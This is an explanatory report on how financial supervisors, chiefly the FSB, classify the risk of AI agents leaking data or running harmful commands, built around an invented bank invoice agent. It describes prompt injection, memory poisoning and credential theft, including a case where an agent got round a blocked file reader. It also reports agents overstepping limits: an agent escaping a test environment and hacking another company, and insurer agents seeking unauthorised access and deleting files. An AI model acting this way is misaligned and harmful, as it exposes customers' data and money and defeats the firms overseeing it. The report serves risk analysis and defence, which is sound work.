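# How financial supervisors model the risk of AI agents leaking data or executing harmful commands

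## AI agents in finance and the authorities that supervise them

An AI agent is a computer system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal with limited human direction. Financial firms already use agents for fraud detection, customer service and back-office work, as The Standard reported in *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). These agents may need access to customer databases, email or payment systems. Financial supervisors, the public authorities that oversee banks, insurers and investment firms, warn that an agent with this access could leak confidential data or execute a harmful command before staff can step in. This could happen because an attacker has taken control of the agent, because it is pursuing a goal the firm never intended, or because it has made a mistake.

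The main international text on the subject is a set of twelve recommended practices from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities. The FSB published a draft in June 2026 and the final version in October.

### The parts of an agent

Most current agents have a large language model at their core. Developers train this program on huge quantities of text, and it produces more text when given some. The model can only produce text, so ordinary software around it turns its output into actions.

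The firm writes the instructions, which set out the task and its limits, and the software includes them in the model's input at every step. Memory holds the results of earlier steps, and sometimes notes from earlier jobs or a library of company documents. If there is a library, the software searches it and adds the relevant passages to the model's input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation.

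Tools are the resources outside the model that an agent can use, such as a database query, an email account, a code runner or a payment interface. To use a tool, the model produces a short structured request, for instance the name of a query and a customer number. The software runs the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The software also presents credentials with each request, meaning the passwords, keys or access tokens that the database or payment system requires. What an agent can do to a bank depends on these credentials at least as much as on the model. A payments key lets even a weak model move money, which a more capable model with only read access to one table cannot do.

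The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) describes a cycle in which the agent breaks its goal into sub-tasks, selects and calls a tool, observes the result and revises its approach. The agent repeats this cycle until the model's output marks the job as finished or the software stops it. The FSB noted in its June draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), that an agent may go through hundreds of intermediate steps and err at any of them.

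### An invented example: the invoice agent

This report uses one invented example throughout. A bank pays suppliers' invoices for its business customers and gives the clerical work to an agent. The agent reads email arriving in a shared mailbox, looks up customer records, sends messages to customers and suppliers, and queues payments for the payment system to release.

Suppose a printing firm emails an invoice for £4,800, addressed to one of the bank's customers. The model reads the message and requests the customer's record, which shows that the customer last paid the firm through a different account from the one on the invoice. Nobody wrote a rule for this case, but with the mismatch now in its input, the model drafts a message asking the customer to confirm the change, and the software sends it. A reply arrives the next morning, the model reads it, and the payment goes into the queue.

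A chatbot built on the same model could have read the same invoice and given the same advice, but an employee would then have decided whether to write to the customer or pay the printer. With the agent, the model's text is the command, and it can be carried out without an employee's approval unless the bank requires it.

Banks automated invoice processing long before language models existed. In a conventional program, a programmer decides in advance which fields to read, which checks to run and what happens when a check fails. The same input always gives the same result, and a person deals with any invoice in an unexpected format. An agent can handle the unexpected format because the model selects the steps as it goes, but this also creates risk. In an annex to the June draft, the FSB described a firm that pairs an agent with a language model for a short, well-defined list of operational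 tasks. The pairing introduces chance, so the agent might repeat a task, do things in the wrong order or try to act outside its permitted range. The invoice agent, for example, might pay the same invoice twice, pay before the customer has confirmed, or open unrelated records.

Many real systems fall between these types. The FSB's draft describes a large insurer that receives about 4,000 emailed requests a month for a preliminary view on whether it would insure a client. Its AI system now reads each email and drafts the assessment in about 45 seconds, a task that used to take staff one to three days. The underwriting team then reviews the draft. The assessment matters commercially, but the system appears to follow the same steps each time. The FSB classifies it under operational efficiency and does not call it an agent.

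### What financial firms do with agents

The FSB's most detailed example of an agent comes from a large internationally active bank. The bank already monitored more than 80 million signals a day from card payments, online payments and customers' use of its digital channels. Its own data scientists and engineers then spent three months building an agent that continuously searches these signals for new fraud patterns, assesses how severe they are and proposes detection rules to intercept them. The bank's fraud analytics team reviews and approves every new rule before it takes effect.

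According to the FSB, the agent has contributed to writing or updating three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. It also helped reduce fraud losses by more than a fifth year on year in the first half of the bank's 2026 financial year. How much of that fall was due to the agent is unclear, because the comparison covers two half-years at one bank, with no control group, and fraud losses also depend on criminals' activity and the bank's other defences. The case is good evidence that a bank can get useful work from an agent while its staff make the final decisions, but weaker evidence about agents that act unsupervised.

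Elsewhere, firms look cautious, at least where AI could move money. The FSB found little evidence of generative AI (AI that produces new text, images or code) in fully autonomous trading. Firms are exploring agents that would scan the news, generate trading signals and prepare trade instructions. Some banks and brokers already give traders a research agent that compares hedging strategies across several sources of market data. In the annex example of the operational agent, the firm bars the agent from all financial transactions until further testing, which includes reviewers trying to persuade it to exceed its limits. Deploying the invoice agent with access to the payment queue would be much less cautious.

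The most widely cited figure for the industry as a whole comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which surveyed 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 203 were fintechs (young, technology-led companies) and 149 were traditional institutions. The survey found that 52% of firms reported "active adoption" of agentic AI, but 29% were running pilots and only 23% had reached the stages it calls "scaling" or "transforming". Fintechs led traditional institutions by 57% to 45%, but nearly all of that lead was in pilots. At the more mature stages, the figures were 25% for fintechs and 23% for traditional institutions.

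These numbers probably don't apply very well to a large bank. Participation was voluntary, the firms assessed themselves, and the Cambridge researchers warn that firms keen on AI may have been more likely to answer. More than a third of the firms had fewer than 50 employees, and only 19 had more than 50,000. But adoption has very likely risen since the fieldwork closed in January 2026.

The survey defines agentic AI as systems that pursue a goal through autonomous sequences of steps, but no one checked the firms' systems against that definition. A firm could easily have counted a chatbot with a search function or a fixed workflow like the insurer's. This seems more likely because 53% of the firms spend less than $100,000 a year on AI yet report high maturity in generative and agentic AI. The survey attributes this to ready-made products from AI vendors, which need little engineering. That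 may well be right, and it would also mean that many of these "agents" are features of a bought product with a narrow reach.

The university's publicity, Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), describes the same 52% more cautiously, as "experimenting" with agentic AI. The chipmaker NVIDIA, whose figures the Cambridge team quotes, found 42% of financial institutions using or assessing agents and 21% with agents in production. Assessing is a looser test than piloting, so NVIDIA's 42% should have been higher than Cambridge's 52%. The two sources must differ in whom they asked or what they counted. Their figures are close only for live use, so the safer estimate for early 2026 is that between a fifth and a quarter of the firms that answer such surveys have agents in production. That estimate does not show how many of the agents can write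 to a database or handle payments.

### Who supervises

International bodies in financial supervision mostly write standards and guidance, while national authorities can also compel firms to act. The FSB sits at the top of the international level and brings together national authorities and the specialised standard-setters. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets standards for banks, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) for securities markets, and the International Association of Insurance Supervisors for insurers. None of these bodies can fine a bank, and the FSB's charter provides that its decisions create no legal rights or obligations.

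National authorities hold the legal power to supervise financial firms, though in the European Union they share it with EU bodies such as the European Central Bank. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, oversees the soundness of banks and insurers, while the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers and behave in markets. Germany has BaFin, Canada has OSFI, and the Monetary Authority of Singapore is both central bank and supervisor. National officials also contribute to international work. Ho Hern Shin, a deputy managing director of the Singapore authority, led the FSB's work on AI practices.

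These authorities supervise firms rather than the agents themselves, and they often have no direct authority over the company that trained the model. It therefore matters whom they hold responsible when an agent does damage. In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 38% of regulators placed primary responsibility on the financial institution, which was their most common answer. Only 18% of firms agreed, and the most common answer among firms was to decide case by case.

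Supervisors also have less first-hand experience of the technology than firms. In the same survey, 28% of regulators were piloting or using agentic AI, against 52% of firms, and the Cambridge researchers treat the gap as a possible source of risk. An authority can inspect a bank's agent without running one of its own, but an examiner who has never watched an agent go wrong will find it harder to judge a bank's assurance that its agent will behave as intended.

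### What the documents oblige firms to do

Supervisors write about AI agents in several kinds of document, and a sentence such as "firms should limit what an agent can access" carries very different weight depending on which kind it appears in.

A binding rule is a law, such as the EU's AI Act, or a regulation that an authority issues under powers the law gives it. A firm that breaks one risks a fine, an order to change its practice or, at worst, the loss of its licence. A guideline, such as OSFI's on model risk or BaFin's on technology risks in the use of AI, sets out how a supervisor expects firms to meet their duties. Departing from a guideline is not usually an offence in itself, but the firm should expect to explain the departure at its next examination, and the supervisor may conclude that the firm has broken the binding duty behind the guideline. Letters that supervisors send to the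 whole industry, such as the Australian supervisor's April 2026 letter on AI, work in much the same way.

Some publications give examples of good and poor practice. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) draws them from the authority's supervisory work and its schemes for testing AI with firms. Research papers, such as the Hong Kong Monetary Authority's 2024 paper on generative AI, impose no obligations, but they often show what the authority is worried about, and their content may later appear in a guideline.

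A consultation is a draft that an authority publishes for comment before it settles the text. In its June announcement, the FSB (2026) asked for responses by 22 July and promised a final report in October, which it published on the 15th. The comments led the FSB to add material on agentic AI, documentation, transparency and third-party risks, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). Readers can easily lose track of which stage a text has reached. In its own reference list, the FSB cites a Singapore document of November 2025 as "Guidelines", but the link leads to a consultation paper on proposed guidelines.

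The FSB's practices remain voluntary in their final form. The June draft describes them as a "menu", and larger firms, or firms that use AI in critical functions, may need to adopt more of them. Boards will probably still take them seriously. The law firm Skadden told its clients in *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) that the practices set no new standard but would probably influence supervisors, because they bring together expectations already emerging among the major financial regulators. A bank that ignores the practices breaks no rule, but its national supervisor, which has legal powers, may then ask it the same questions.

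### Threat models

A threat model is a structured account of what could go wrong with a system, who or what would cause it, by what route, and what harm would result. Security engineers write one before they choose defences, because a defence that blocks one route may not block another.

The invoice agent could leak a customer's record with or without an attacker. An outsider could hide a command in the text of an invoice, an attack called prompt injection. The command would pass from the mailbox to the model, which would retrieve the record from the customer database and send it out through the email account. The agent could also leak the record while trying to be helpful, if the printing company asked why its invoice was still unpaid and the agent pasted the customer's entire file into the reply. The harm would be the same, and the record would again travel from the database out through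 the email account. A filter that catches suspicious text in incoming email might stop the attacker but would not stop the helpful reply. Either leak would be far smaller if the database returned only the few fields that an invoice check requires.

Firms have begun to test for such failures. According to DIGIT, the FSB's final report describes a large life insurer whose testers found they could manipulate AI agents into trying to access systems without authorization. One agent tried to delete data files.

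## How supervisors describe and classify the risk

Under the FSB's June draft, both of the invoice agent's leaks would count as "data breaches", whether an attacker or the agent's own mistake caused them. The FSB attributes seven risks, including data breaches, to the high autonomy of AI agents, and warns that these risks can materialise very quickly.

The list of what supervisors think could go wrong fills less than two pages. It contains no descriptions of incidents, estimates of frequency or citations of other authorities, so evidence for each risk has to come from elsewhere.

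### The seven risks in the FSB's draft

The list begins with unauthorised actions. A firm sets an agent's goals, but the FSB says the agent can also set or modify its objectives in response to what it learns while working. It might then do something illegal, unethical or unauthorised without human approval, and staff might be unable to reverse it. The FSB does not say who would be harmed, but in the invoice example it would be the customer whose money went to the wrong account, and the bank if it had to refund the customer.

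The claim about objectives is most plausible for sub-goals, because the model produces these itself, whereas its main goal is normally included in every input as part of the firm's instructions. For example, an agent told to pay a supplier might adopt the sub-goal of finding out who owns a bank account, which could lead it to open records that the bank never meant it to open. The list gives no example of an agent that replaced its main goal.

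The word "unauthorised" also covers two situations that a bank would have to handle differently. If the invoice agent requests payroll data that its credentials do not cover, the database rejects the request, so access limits are enough. If the agent pays an invoice that the customer has disputed, its credentials are valid and access limits do not block the payment. To stop it, the bank needs a rule about which payments are acceptable, or a person who checks.

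Erroneous actions are harmful steps that follow from a wrong decision. The FSB's examples of causes are goal misalignment, insufficient information and reward hacking, in which a system scores well by a shortcut that defeats the purpose of its task. The category therefore includes both misalignment and plain error, which can need different fixes. If an agent pays the wrong supplier because the customer's record is out of date, an up-to-date record would prevent the mistake. It would not stop a misaligned agent that pays invoices unchecked because the bank measures it by the number it closes.

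According to the FSB, some erroneous actions may appear only once the agent is in live use, and staff may find it very difficult to detect them in real time. The FSB suggests that a firm may sometimes need another AI agent to monitor the first. That would help with the volume of actions to check, but the second agent could easily miss the first one's errors if both use the same underlying model.

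Two nearly identical items, "data breaches" and "additional data security and privacy risks", concern data. Both cover the risk that an agent may expose or manipulate customer details, trade secrets or internal communications, and both list its failure to recognise sensitive data as a cause. The main difference is that only the first mentions attackers, who might exploit an agent's vulnerabilities. The potential victims (customers, the firm and staff whose messages leak) are clearer here than elsewhere on the list.

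"Manipulate" can include harm that involves no leak. If the invoice agent overwrote a supplier's account number in a customer's record, no data would leave the bank, but every later payment to that supplier would go to the wrong account.

The item on connected systems concerns agents' links to databases, programming interfaces, other information and communication technology (ICT) systems and other agents. A compromised or malfunctioning agent could disrupt any of these. The FSB also warns that agents may collude, for example to delete code or to flood a service with traffic until it fails, and that several agents may behave in unforeseen ways even without colluding.

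The list gives no example of collusion. In an unplanned interaction, the invoice agent might request a missing reference from a supplier's automated mailbox, receive a standard form, and send the request again, until the two systems have exchanged thousands of messages overnight. The harm could reach companies that never chose to use an agent, since a connected system may belong to a supplier or another bank.

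Inadequate human oversight is a missing defence rather than something an agent does. The FSB argues that as firms use more agents, people cannot practically monitor the agents' decisions in real time. Agents could then depart from the firm's intentions, or from its risk appetite (the amount and type of risk its board accepts), before staff notice or can step in. Requiring human approval for every action does not necessarily solve this, because a clerk who approves 400 payments an hour, for example, has nine seconds for each. Elsewhere in the draft, the FSB calls it a misconception that human involvement ensures effective oversight, and advises firms to investigate when people always approve an agent's recommendations unchanged.

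The remaining item covers risks that challenge traditional cyber security controls, with two examples. Attackers might plant malicious data in an agent's knowledge base to influence its behaviour over time, which the FSB calls memory poisoning. Agents might also devise novel ways to evade detection. The bank would respond differently to the two, because an agent that evades detection may have no attacker behind it to find and shut out.

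The FSB leaves prompt injection off the list and describes it two pages earlier, among the cyber risks of AI in general, along with jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety limits) and other malicious inputs. A board member who read only the passage on agents would miss one of the best-known ways to take over an agent.

### Overlaps, and a more useful way to rank agents

Suppose an attacker plants a note in the invoice agent's document library saying that an outside auditor must receive copies of customer records. Weeks later the agent retrieves the note and sends the records. This incident would fit five of the seven headings. It is a challenge to cyber controls because the attacker poisoned the agent's memory. It is also a data breach, a data security and privacy risk, an unauthorised action and, if nobody noticed in time, a failure of oversight.

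The headings overlap because some are causes, some are harms and some are missing defences. Misalignment in particular is spread across three of them. The FSB's draft mentions it by name under erroneous actions, but puts two other forms of it, an agent modifying its own objectives and an agent pursuing objectives the firm never intended, under unauthorised actions and inadequate oversight. The draft leaves an agent misunderstanding an unclear instruction off the list and treats it as an operational risk in the section on cyber and ICT, although the result would also be an erroneous action.

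None of this matters much if a board uses the list to prompt discussion. But if a supervisor used it to collect incident reports, the same event would appear under several headings and the totals would mean little.

The draft's advice on assessing individual uses of AI is more helpful for deciding which agents need attention. The FSB separates materiality from risk. Materiality is how much a use of AI matters to the firm's viability, critical operations and ability to meet its legal duties. Risk is the attributes of that use that could harm the firm or its customers. An agent with a minor task can still be high risk if it can access sensitive data or ICT systems, because it could do serious damage if it "accidentally or intentionally" acted outside its limits. The FSB does not explain what it would mean for an agent to do this intentionally, but it evidently wants firms to plan for more than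 accidents.

A firm should assess attributes such as the agent's autonomy and capabilities, its access to systems and data, the range of actions open to it and how feasible human oversight is. The FSB adds in a footnote that some AI systems have proved capable of actions that nobody designed them for or expected. Firms assess what the risk would be without safeguards and what it is with them. They repeat the assessment periodically and after events such as an incident.

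If the bank took away the invoice agent's access to the payment queue and left it to sort invoices into folders, the agent's materiality would fall sharply. But it could leak as much data as before if it could still read the entire customer database and send email.

### What the final report changed

The FSB's final report of October 2026 goes further on agents than the draft. The FSB attributed this to feedback on the draft, firms' growing interest in the technology, and the distinct risks and controls involved, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The FSB now calls for more intensive human oversight in higher-risk uses and says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval.

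The FSB's June draft already suggested that firms define which actions an agent may never take and which need human approval. It also suggested that one or two people approve transactions above a certain value, and that agents have no direct access to payment systems. So the change may be mostly in emphasis, and its effect will depend on which triggers firms choose. The printing firm's £4,800 invoice would go through without review if approval were required only above £10,000, but it would be caught if a change of bank details also required approval.

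The FSB also removed the draft's recommendation that firms with a growing number of agents adapt their human resources controls and treat the agents as "synthetic employees". The FSB now warns instead that agents reason differently from people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways, The Express Tribune reports.

The comparison with employees had some merit. Like a new clerk, an agent needs its own identity, limited access and a manager who answers for its work, and the draft separately recommended individual identifiers for agents. But human resources controls also rely on common sense and fear of dismissal, which a bank cannot assume in an agent. A clerk told to "clear the backlog by Friday" knows that this does not mean paying every invoice unread, and that doing so could get them fired. An agent has no job to lose and might take the instruction literally. The new wording treats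 an unexpected reading of a goal as something to plan for, which seems safer.

The final report appears to keep much of the substance of the June list. DIGIT's summary of the report includes warnings that increasingly autonomous systems could act unpredictably, take unauthorised actions or disrupt connected infrastructure. The life insurer's test, in which agents tried to get into systems without authorisation, gives the FSB a concrete case of this kind from a financial firm.

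### The bank's own agents and an outsider's AI

Supervisors often discuss the risk that a bank's own AI agents could leak its data or move its money together with the risk that criminals could use AI to do the same. A single list in the FSB's June draft covers both AI-enabled attacks and direct attacks on AI. It includes fake audio or video of staff with authority to approve large payments, models that find and exploit software flaws on their own, prompt injection, and the poisoning of training data. A bank that used no AI would still be exposed to the first two, but not to prompt injection against its own systems.

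The distinction affects how to read the draft's most explicit description of theft and unauthorised transactions at scale, which comes from a scenario about an outsider's AI. The Cross-Market Operational Resilience Group, a British forum of public authorities and private firms, keeps a library of "severe but plausible" scenarios that firms can use to test whether they would keep running through a disruption. The 2026 edition added AI scenarios. In one, an attacker uses generative and agentic AI to bypass a firm's internal controls and create staff accounts, then uses those accounts to steal data, make unauthorised transactions and commit fraud, all at scale.

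In the FSB's summary of this scenario, the damage comes through fake staff accounts, and the bank's own agents play no part. A human intruder could also create such accounts, but more slowly. The scenario is a planning exercise, not a forecast or a record of a real event. The draft mentions data exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of data, when it recommends AI-powered firewalls as a defence, but it does not specify that the bank's own agent would be taking the data. The FSB's list of agentic risks includes exposed data and unauthorised actions at great speed, but it describes no comparable mass theft.

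Public warnings from the top of the FSB have mostly been about threats from outsiders. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, chairs the FSB. In August 2026, in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, Bailey (2026) warned officials from the G20 group of large economies about the risks of frontier AI, the most advanced models available. He called the cyber risk from these models the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system, as reported by Martin (2026) in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*. He also urged firms to prepare for disruption that hits several of them at once. The letter creates no obligations for banks, but the Bank of England, which Bailey runs, supervises some of the world's largest.

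When it announced the draft, the FSB (2026) said it had not developed the recommended practices to address the recent risks from frontier models, although some of the practices would help. A warning in Bailey's letter is therefore not evidence that supervisors consider banks' own agents an equally urgent problem.

Some recent incidents fall into both categories. The Express Tribune reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face was attacked by an outsider's AI, while OpenAI's own agent acted without authorisation. Martin describes a wider pattern of advanced models engaging in unauthorised activity against other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute.

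These incidents make the FSB's warnings about unauthorised actions and new ways of getting round security much harder to dismiss as speculation. But they happened during cybersecurity evaluations at AI developers and a government institute, and an invoice agent with three tools and a narrow task has fewer opportunities to act this way. A bank's own agent might break into a supplier's systems, or another company's agent might break into the bank's systems with no criminal involved.

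In October 2026, the security company CrowdStrike said a person in China had likely used a Chinese-developed AI agent and Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code in an attack on South Korean banks, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). Because the AI was the attacker's, limits on what the banks' own agents could do would not have protected them.

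### How other authorities approach the subject

In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore consulted on guidelines for managing AI risk. It issued the final version in October 2026, the same month as the FSB's report. Because the guidelines come from a national supervisor, they have more force than the FSB's voluntary practices.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore also works with industry through Project MindForge, a group of financial firms, industry associations, technology companies and consultants that it convened in 2023. According to the FSB, the group published a paper on the risks and opportunities of generative AI for banks in November 2023 and a toolkit for managing AI risk in March 2026. Similarly, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority set up an AI Consortium in May 2025 to hear from firms and others about how the financial sector uses AI.

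The FSB's draft also draws on input from financial firms and their technology vendors. Consulting them is sensible because they run the agents and see them fail. But they also sell or profit from the technology, and they have reason to prefer voluntary practices to binding rules. The FSB strengthened its text on agents after a public consultation, which is a modest sign that industry input has not simply weakened the descriptions.

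IOSCO, the international securities standard-setter, published an AI toolkit in May 2026, a month before the FSB's draft. The toolkit applies only where national securities authorities or firms choose to use it.

In a non-binding paper, the Dubai Financial Services Authority, which supervises firms in the city's international financial centre, instead describes the risk from agents along four dimensions: speed, reach, authority and trust. On a plain reading, these apply to the agent before anything has gone wrong. A bank could ask how quickly the invoice agent acts, how many systems it can access, what it may do in them and how much people rely on its output.

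This is close to how the FSB's draft assesses individual uses of AI, which considers access to systems, scope of action, feasibility of oversight and reliance on the output. It has a practical advantage over the list of seven risks because a bank can check an agent's credentials to find out which systems it can reach, but has no comparable way to check whether the agent will misunderstand a goal.

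For more detailed guidance on managing cyber and ICT risk in firms' use of AI, the FSB cites 2026 publications by the German, Australian and Canadian supervisors and the UK authorities. For model risk, the danger that a firm relies on a model that is wrong or misused, it cites other texts, including ones from the Canadian supervisor and the US Federal Reserve. A bank's security team could therefore review the same invoice agent as a possible way in for attackers, while its model validators review it as a source of bad decisions. The FSB encourages firms to coordinate these functions, but it groups its own references along the traditional divisions.

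### What examiners were asking in October 2026

Supervisors' questions to individual banks give a better idea of what worries them at a particular moment than published guidance does, but these conversations are normally confidential. The best public account of them is a Reuters report by Anand and colleagues, who spoke to six people familiar with the matter. Reuters published it on 13 October 2026, two days before the FSB's final text appeared.

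In the United States, three top regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks about their use of advanced AI models. They asked whether the banks used technology developed in China, whether they used AI agents in cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems.

The question about control is closest to the FSB's list, and it applies to mistakes and misaligned goals as much as to attacks. A bank could answer it by showing both that it can stop an agent quickly and that it would notice when it needed to. The question about cyber defence concerns a use that the FSB itself encourages. In the June draft, the FSB suggests that firms consider using agents to update software, test security and even fight off other agents. This work requires broad access to the bank's systems, so a defensive agent could do far more damage than the invoice agent if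 an attacker took it over or it made a mistake.

European supervisors focused on recovery, which is a different kind of question from the American ones. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans because they feared that rapid advances in AI could seriously disrupt financial markets sooner than they had expected. A recovery plan is useful whether an outsider's AI, the bank's own agent or an ordinary software fault has brought the systems down. It does little for a customer whose records have leaked, because restoring a database doesn't make the leaked information private again.

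The report relies on six unnamed sources, but not all six support each detail. Two said that the American regulators were questioning banks, three described the questions, and three described the European supervisors' thinking. The report also does not show whether the regulators asked the questions in formal examinations or informal conversations, or how the banks replied. An unnamed senior executive at a large European bank worried about potentially major damage to banking and financial markets within six months, but this was one person's fear and not a supervisory forecast.

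Even so, the account is credible. The American question about control fits the FSB's decision to strengthen its advice on human oversight, and the European concern with recovery fits Bailey's August letter. The journalists' sources say the growing risks may also lead to more formal guidance in some jurisdictions.

### Causes and harms compared

The table below sorts the descriptions by what causes an incident and what harm follows. The first three rows cover the bank's own agents, and the last covers an outsider's AI. The American question about control doesn't specify a harm, so it appears only where it fits best.

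| Cause | Data leaves the bank | A harmful command runs | A service fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker takes over the bank's agent | FSB: attackers exploit an agent's vulnerabilities | FSB: poisoned memory changes what an agent does; DIGIT: the life insurer's test | FSB: a compromised agent disrupts connected systems |
| Agent pursues the wrong goal | Not named directly | FSB: agents modify their objectives or exploit loopholes; US regulators: control of autonomous systems | FSB: agents collude to attack systems |
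| Agent makes a mistake | FSB: an agent fails to recognise sensitive data | FSB: decisions based on too little information, misread instructions; US regulators: control of autonomous systems | FSB: an agent malfunctions, or several interact in unforeseen ways |
| Outsider attacks with its own AI | UK scenario library: data theft | UK scenario library: unauthorised transactions and fraud | Bank of England and European Central Bank: recovery plans |

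The FSB's list is broad, though its headings overlap, and it covers nearly all the cells for the bank's own agents. The evidence is much stronger for some risks than for others. For an attacker taking over an agent, the FSB has a test at a real insurer. For an agent pursuing the wrong goal, the nearest cases are the incidents at AI developers, and it is not always clear whether those agents had a wrong goal or pursued the right one by unauthorized means. Mistakes are probably the most common cause of trouble in everyday use, but supervisors have published little about how often agents make them.

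The FSB has no direct entry for one cell, in which an agent correctly classes a record as sensitive but sends it out because this serves its goal. The FSB attributes leaks to attackers or to an agent's failure to recognise sensitive data. Suppose the bank judges the invoice agent by how quickly suppliers stop complaining. Sending a supplier the customer's full payment history might end a dispute in minutes. Training the agent to recognise confidential records better would not prevent this leak, because the agent need not have misclassified the data, but limiting the fields that the database returns would prevent most of it.

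## Agents taken over by an attacker

An agent is compromised when an attacker has steered its behaviour through its inputs, memory, tools or credentials. For example, a bank's invoice agent might read every email sent to a shared mailbox and have access to the customer database and the payment queue. One email may be enough to compromise it, without the attacker breaking into the bank's network or altering its software.

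### Why takeover is possible

A conventional payment program keeps commands and data apart. It copies the reference on an invoice into a field for references, and whatever the supplier wrote there cannot change what the program does next. A language model instead receives the bank's instructions, the customer's record and the supplier's email as one sequence of text, and produces its next request from all of it.

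Simon Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that language models cannot reliably weigh an instruction by its source. Willison, a programmer, coined the term "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. Nobody has an equally reliable method for language models, because they are useful for their ability to follow instructions in ordinary language.

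A bank can tell the model to ignore any orders it finds in an email, and this helps. But a model may respond differently to the same text on different occasions, and an attacker can phrase an order in endless ways.

### Routes into an agent

The simplest way to take over an agent is to plant an instruction in something it reads, such as an email, a web page or a file. The attacker can hide the instruction from people by writing it in white on a white page or in letters one pixel high. *Security Risks in Agentic AI for Finance* (2026), by the European Financial Services Round Table (EFR), an industry body, describes a hypothetical invoice attachment with hidden instructions to delete the audit logs after processing. This attack works only if the agent can access the logs, which an invoice agent doesn't need to do.

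Memory poisoning lasts longer because the planted material stays in the agent's document library or notes. EFR adds that an agent may store its own past decisions and treat them as authoritative, so one planted decision can shape many later ones. Suppose an attacker writes in the invoice agent's memory that a customer confirmed a supplier's new account by phone. A filter that looks for suspicious instructions would probably miss this false claim because it contains no command. Every later invoice from that supplier would then pass the check.

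Attackers can also compromise a tool or a supplier. Banks often buy agent platforms, models and connectors from other companies or build on free software. EFR's examples include a flaw in an open-source memory component that gives access to other customers' sessions, and a compromised identity-checking agent that lets fake identities through to automated insurance claims. In the insurance case, the insurer's own model might work as intended but receive a false answer from the outside service that checks whether a claimant is genuine.

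An attacker who steals an agent's credentials may not need the model at all. With the invoice agent's payments key, the attacker can send requests directly to the payment system, and the bank's records would show them as the agent's. Attackers can steal credentials through prompt injection. In November 2025, the security company PromptArmor demonstrated this on Antigravity, Google's coding tool (Willison, 2026). Hidden text on a web page led the agent to collect the keys to a cloud account and send them out through its browser. Antigravity's file reader blocked access to the file that held the keys, so the agent read it with a general-purpose command.

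Google had restricted one tool while another had the same access. Willison advises giving coding agents only keys to test accounts with strict spending limits. A bank can't run live payments that way, but it can keep the payments key in the surrounding software, where neither the model nor its tools can read it. An attacker who steered the agent could still misuse the key through the agent but could not steal it.

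### What a leak requires

According to Willison's 2025 analysis, an attacker can steer an agent into handing over private data if the agent has access to that data, reads content the attacker could have written, and can send information out. If the bank removes any one of these conditions, this kind of theft fails even when the model follows the attacker's instruction.

The invoice agent meets all three. If it follows hidden instructions in an invoice to email the customer's full record to an outside address, the database and the email account both accept the agent's requests because its credentials are valid.

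Without access to the customer database, the agent would have no record to send, but it also couldn't notice that the account number on the £4,800 invoice had changed. A narrower fix would let the agent submit an account number and get back only "match" or "no match". It could then leak very little from the database, though a clerk would have to handle any query that needed more detail. The agent would still have access to private data in the mailbox, which holds other customers' invoices.

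Untrusted content is harder to remove, because the agent's job is to read invoices from outside suppliers. The bank could make suppliers enter the amount and account number in a form that accepts only digits, which would leave no room for hidden instructions. However, an ordinary program could process such a form, so the bank would have little reason to use an agent.

Willison considers the ability to send data out the easiest condition to remove. The bank could have the agent draft messages for a clerk to send, or let it write only to addresses already on file. Limiting the addresses would take less of the clerk's time, but it would not stop an attacker who had taken over a real supplier's mailbox.

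OpenAI took the same approach with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that became available in June 2026. It restricts outgoing network requests by fixed rules, without a second model judging each one. OpenAI acknowledges that an injected instruction can still affect an answer's accuracy, and its security chief said the setting is not meant for everyone because it makes the product less useful. Willison welcomed Lockdown Mode but inferred that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker.

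### What a harmful command requires

An attacker can make an agent execute a harmful command if the agent reads untrusted content and has a tool that can change something. Suppose the hidden text in the invoice claims that the customer has already approved a new account, and tells the agent to update the record and queue the payment. The agent can do this without using confidential data or sending the attacker a message. Blocking outgoing email would not stop the theft, because the money leaves through the payment system as a normal payment.

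Taking away the agent's payment tool would prevent the theft. The agent could still prepare each payment for a clerk to release, but the bank would save much less time. The protection would also depend on how carefully the clerk checks each payment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers were asked to approve a coding agent's commands as they worked. In each session, the experimenters replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

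Bank clerks would probably do better, since the testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose. But the testers did worse as a session went on, which is a bad sign for any job that consists of approving one routine request after another.

A fixed rule would use less of the clerk's time. EFR describes a customer-service agent that an attacker manipulates into sending a large "refund" to an outside account. It proposes ordinary software that blocks any refund above a set amount or to a changed account, regardless of the model's output. For the invoice agent, an equivalent rule would hold any payment to an account that the customer has not paid before. Genuine changes of account would then wait until someone had called the customer. The rule also has to cover edits to the customer's record, because a hijacked agent could otherwise change the account there first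 and get the payment past the check.

### Flaws found in real products

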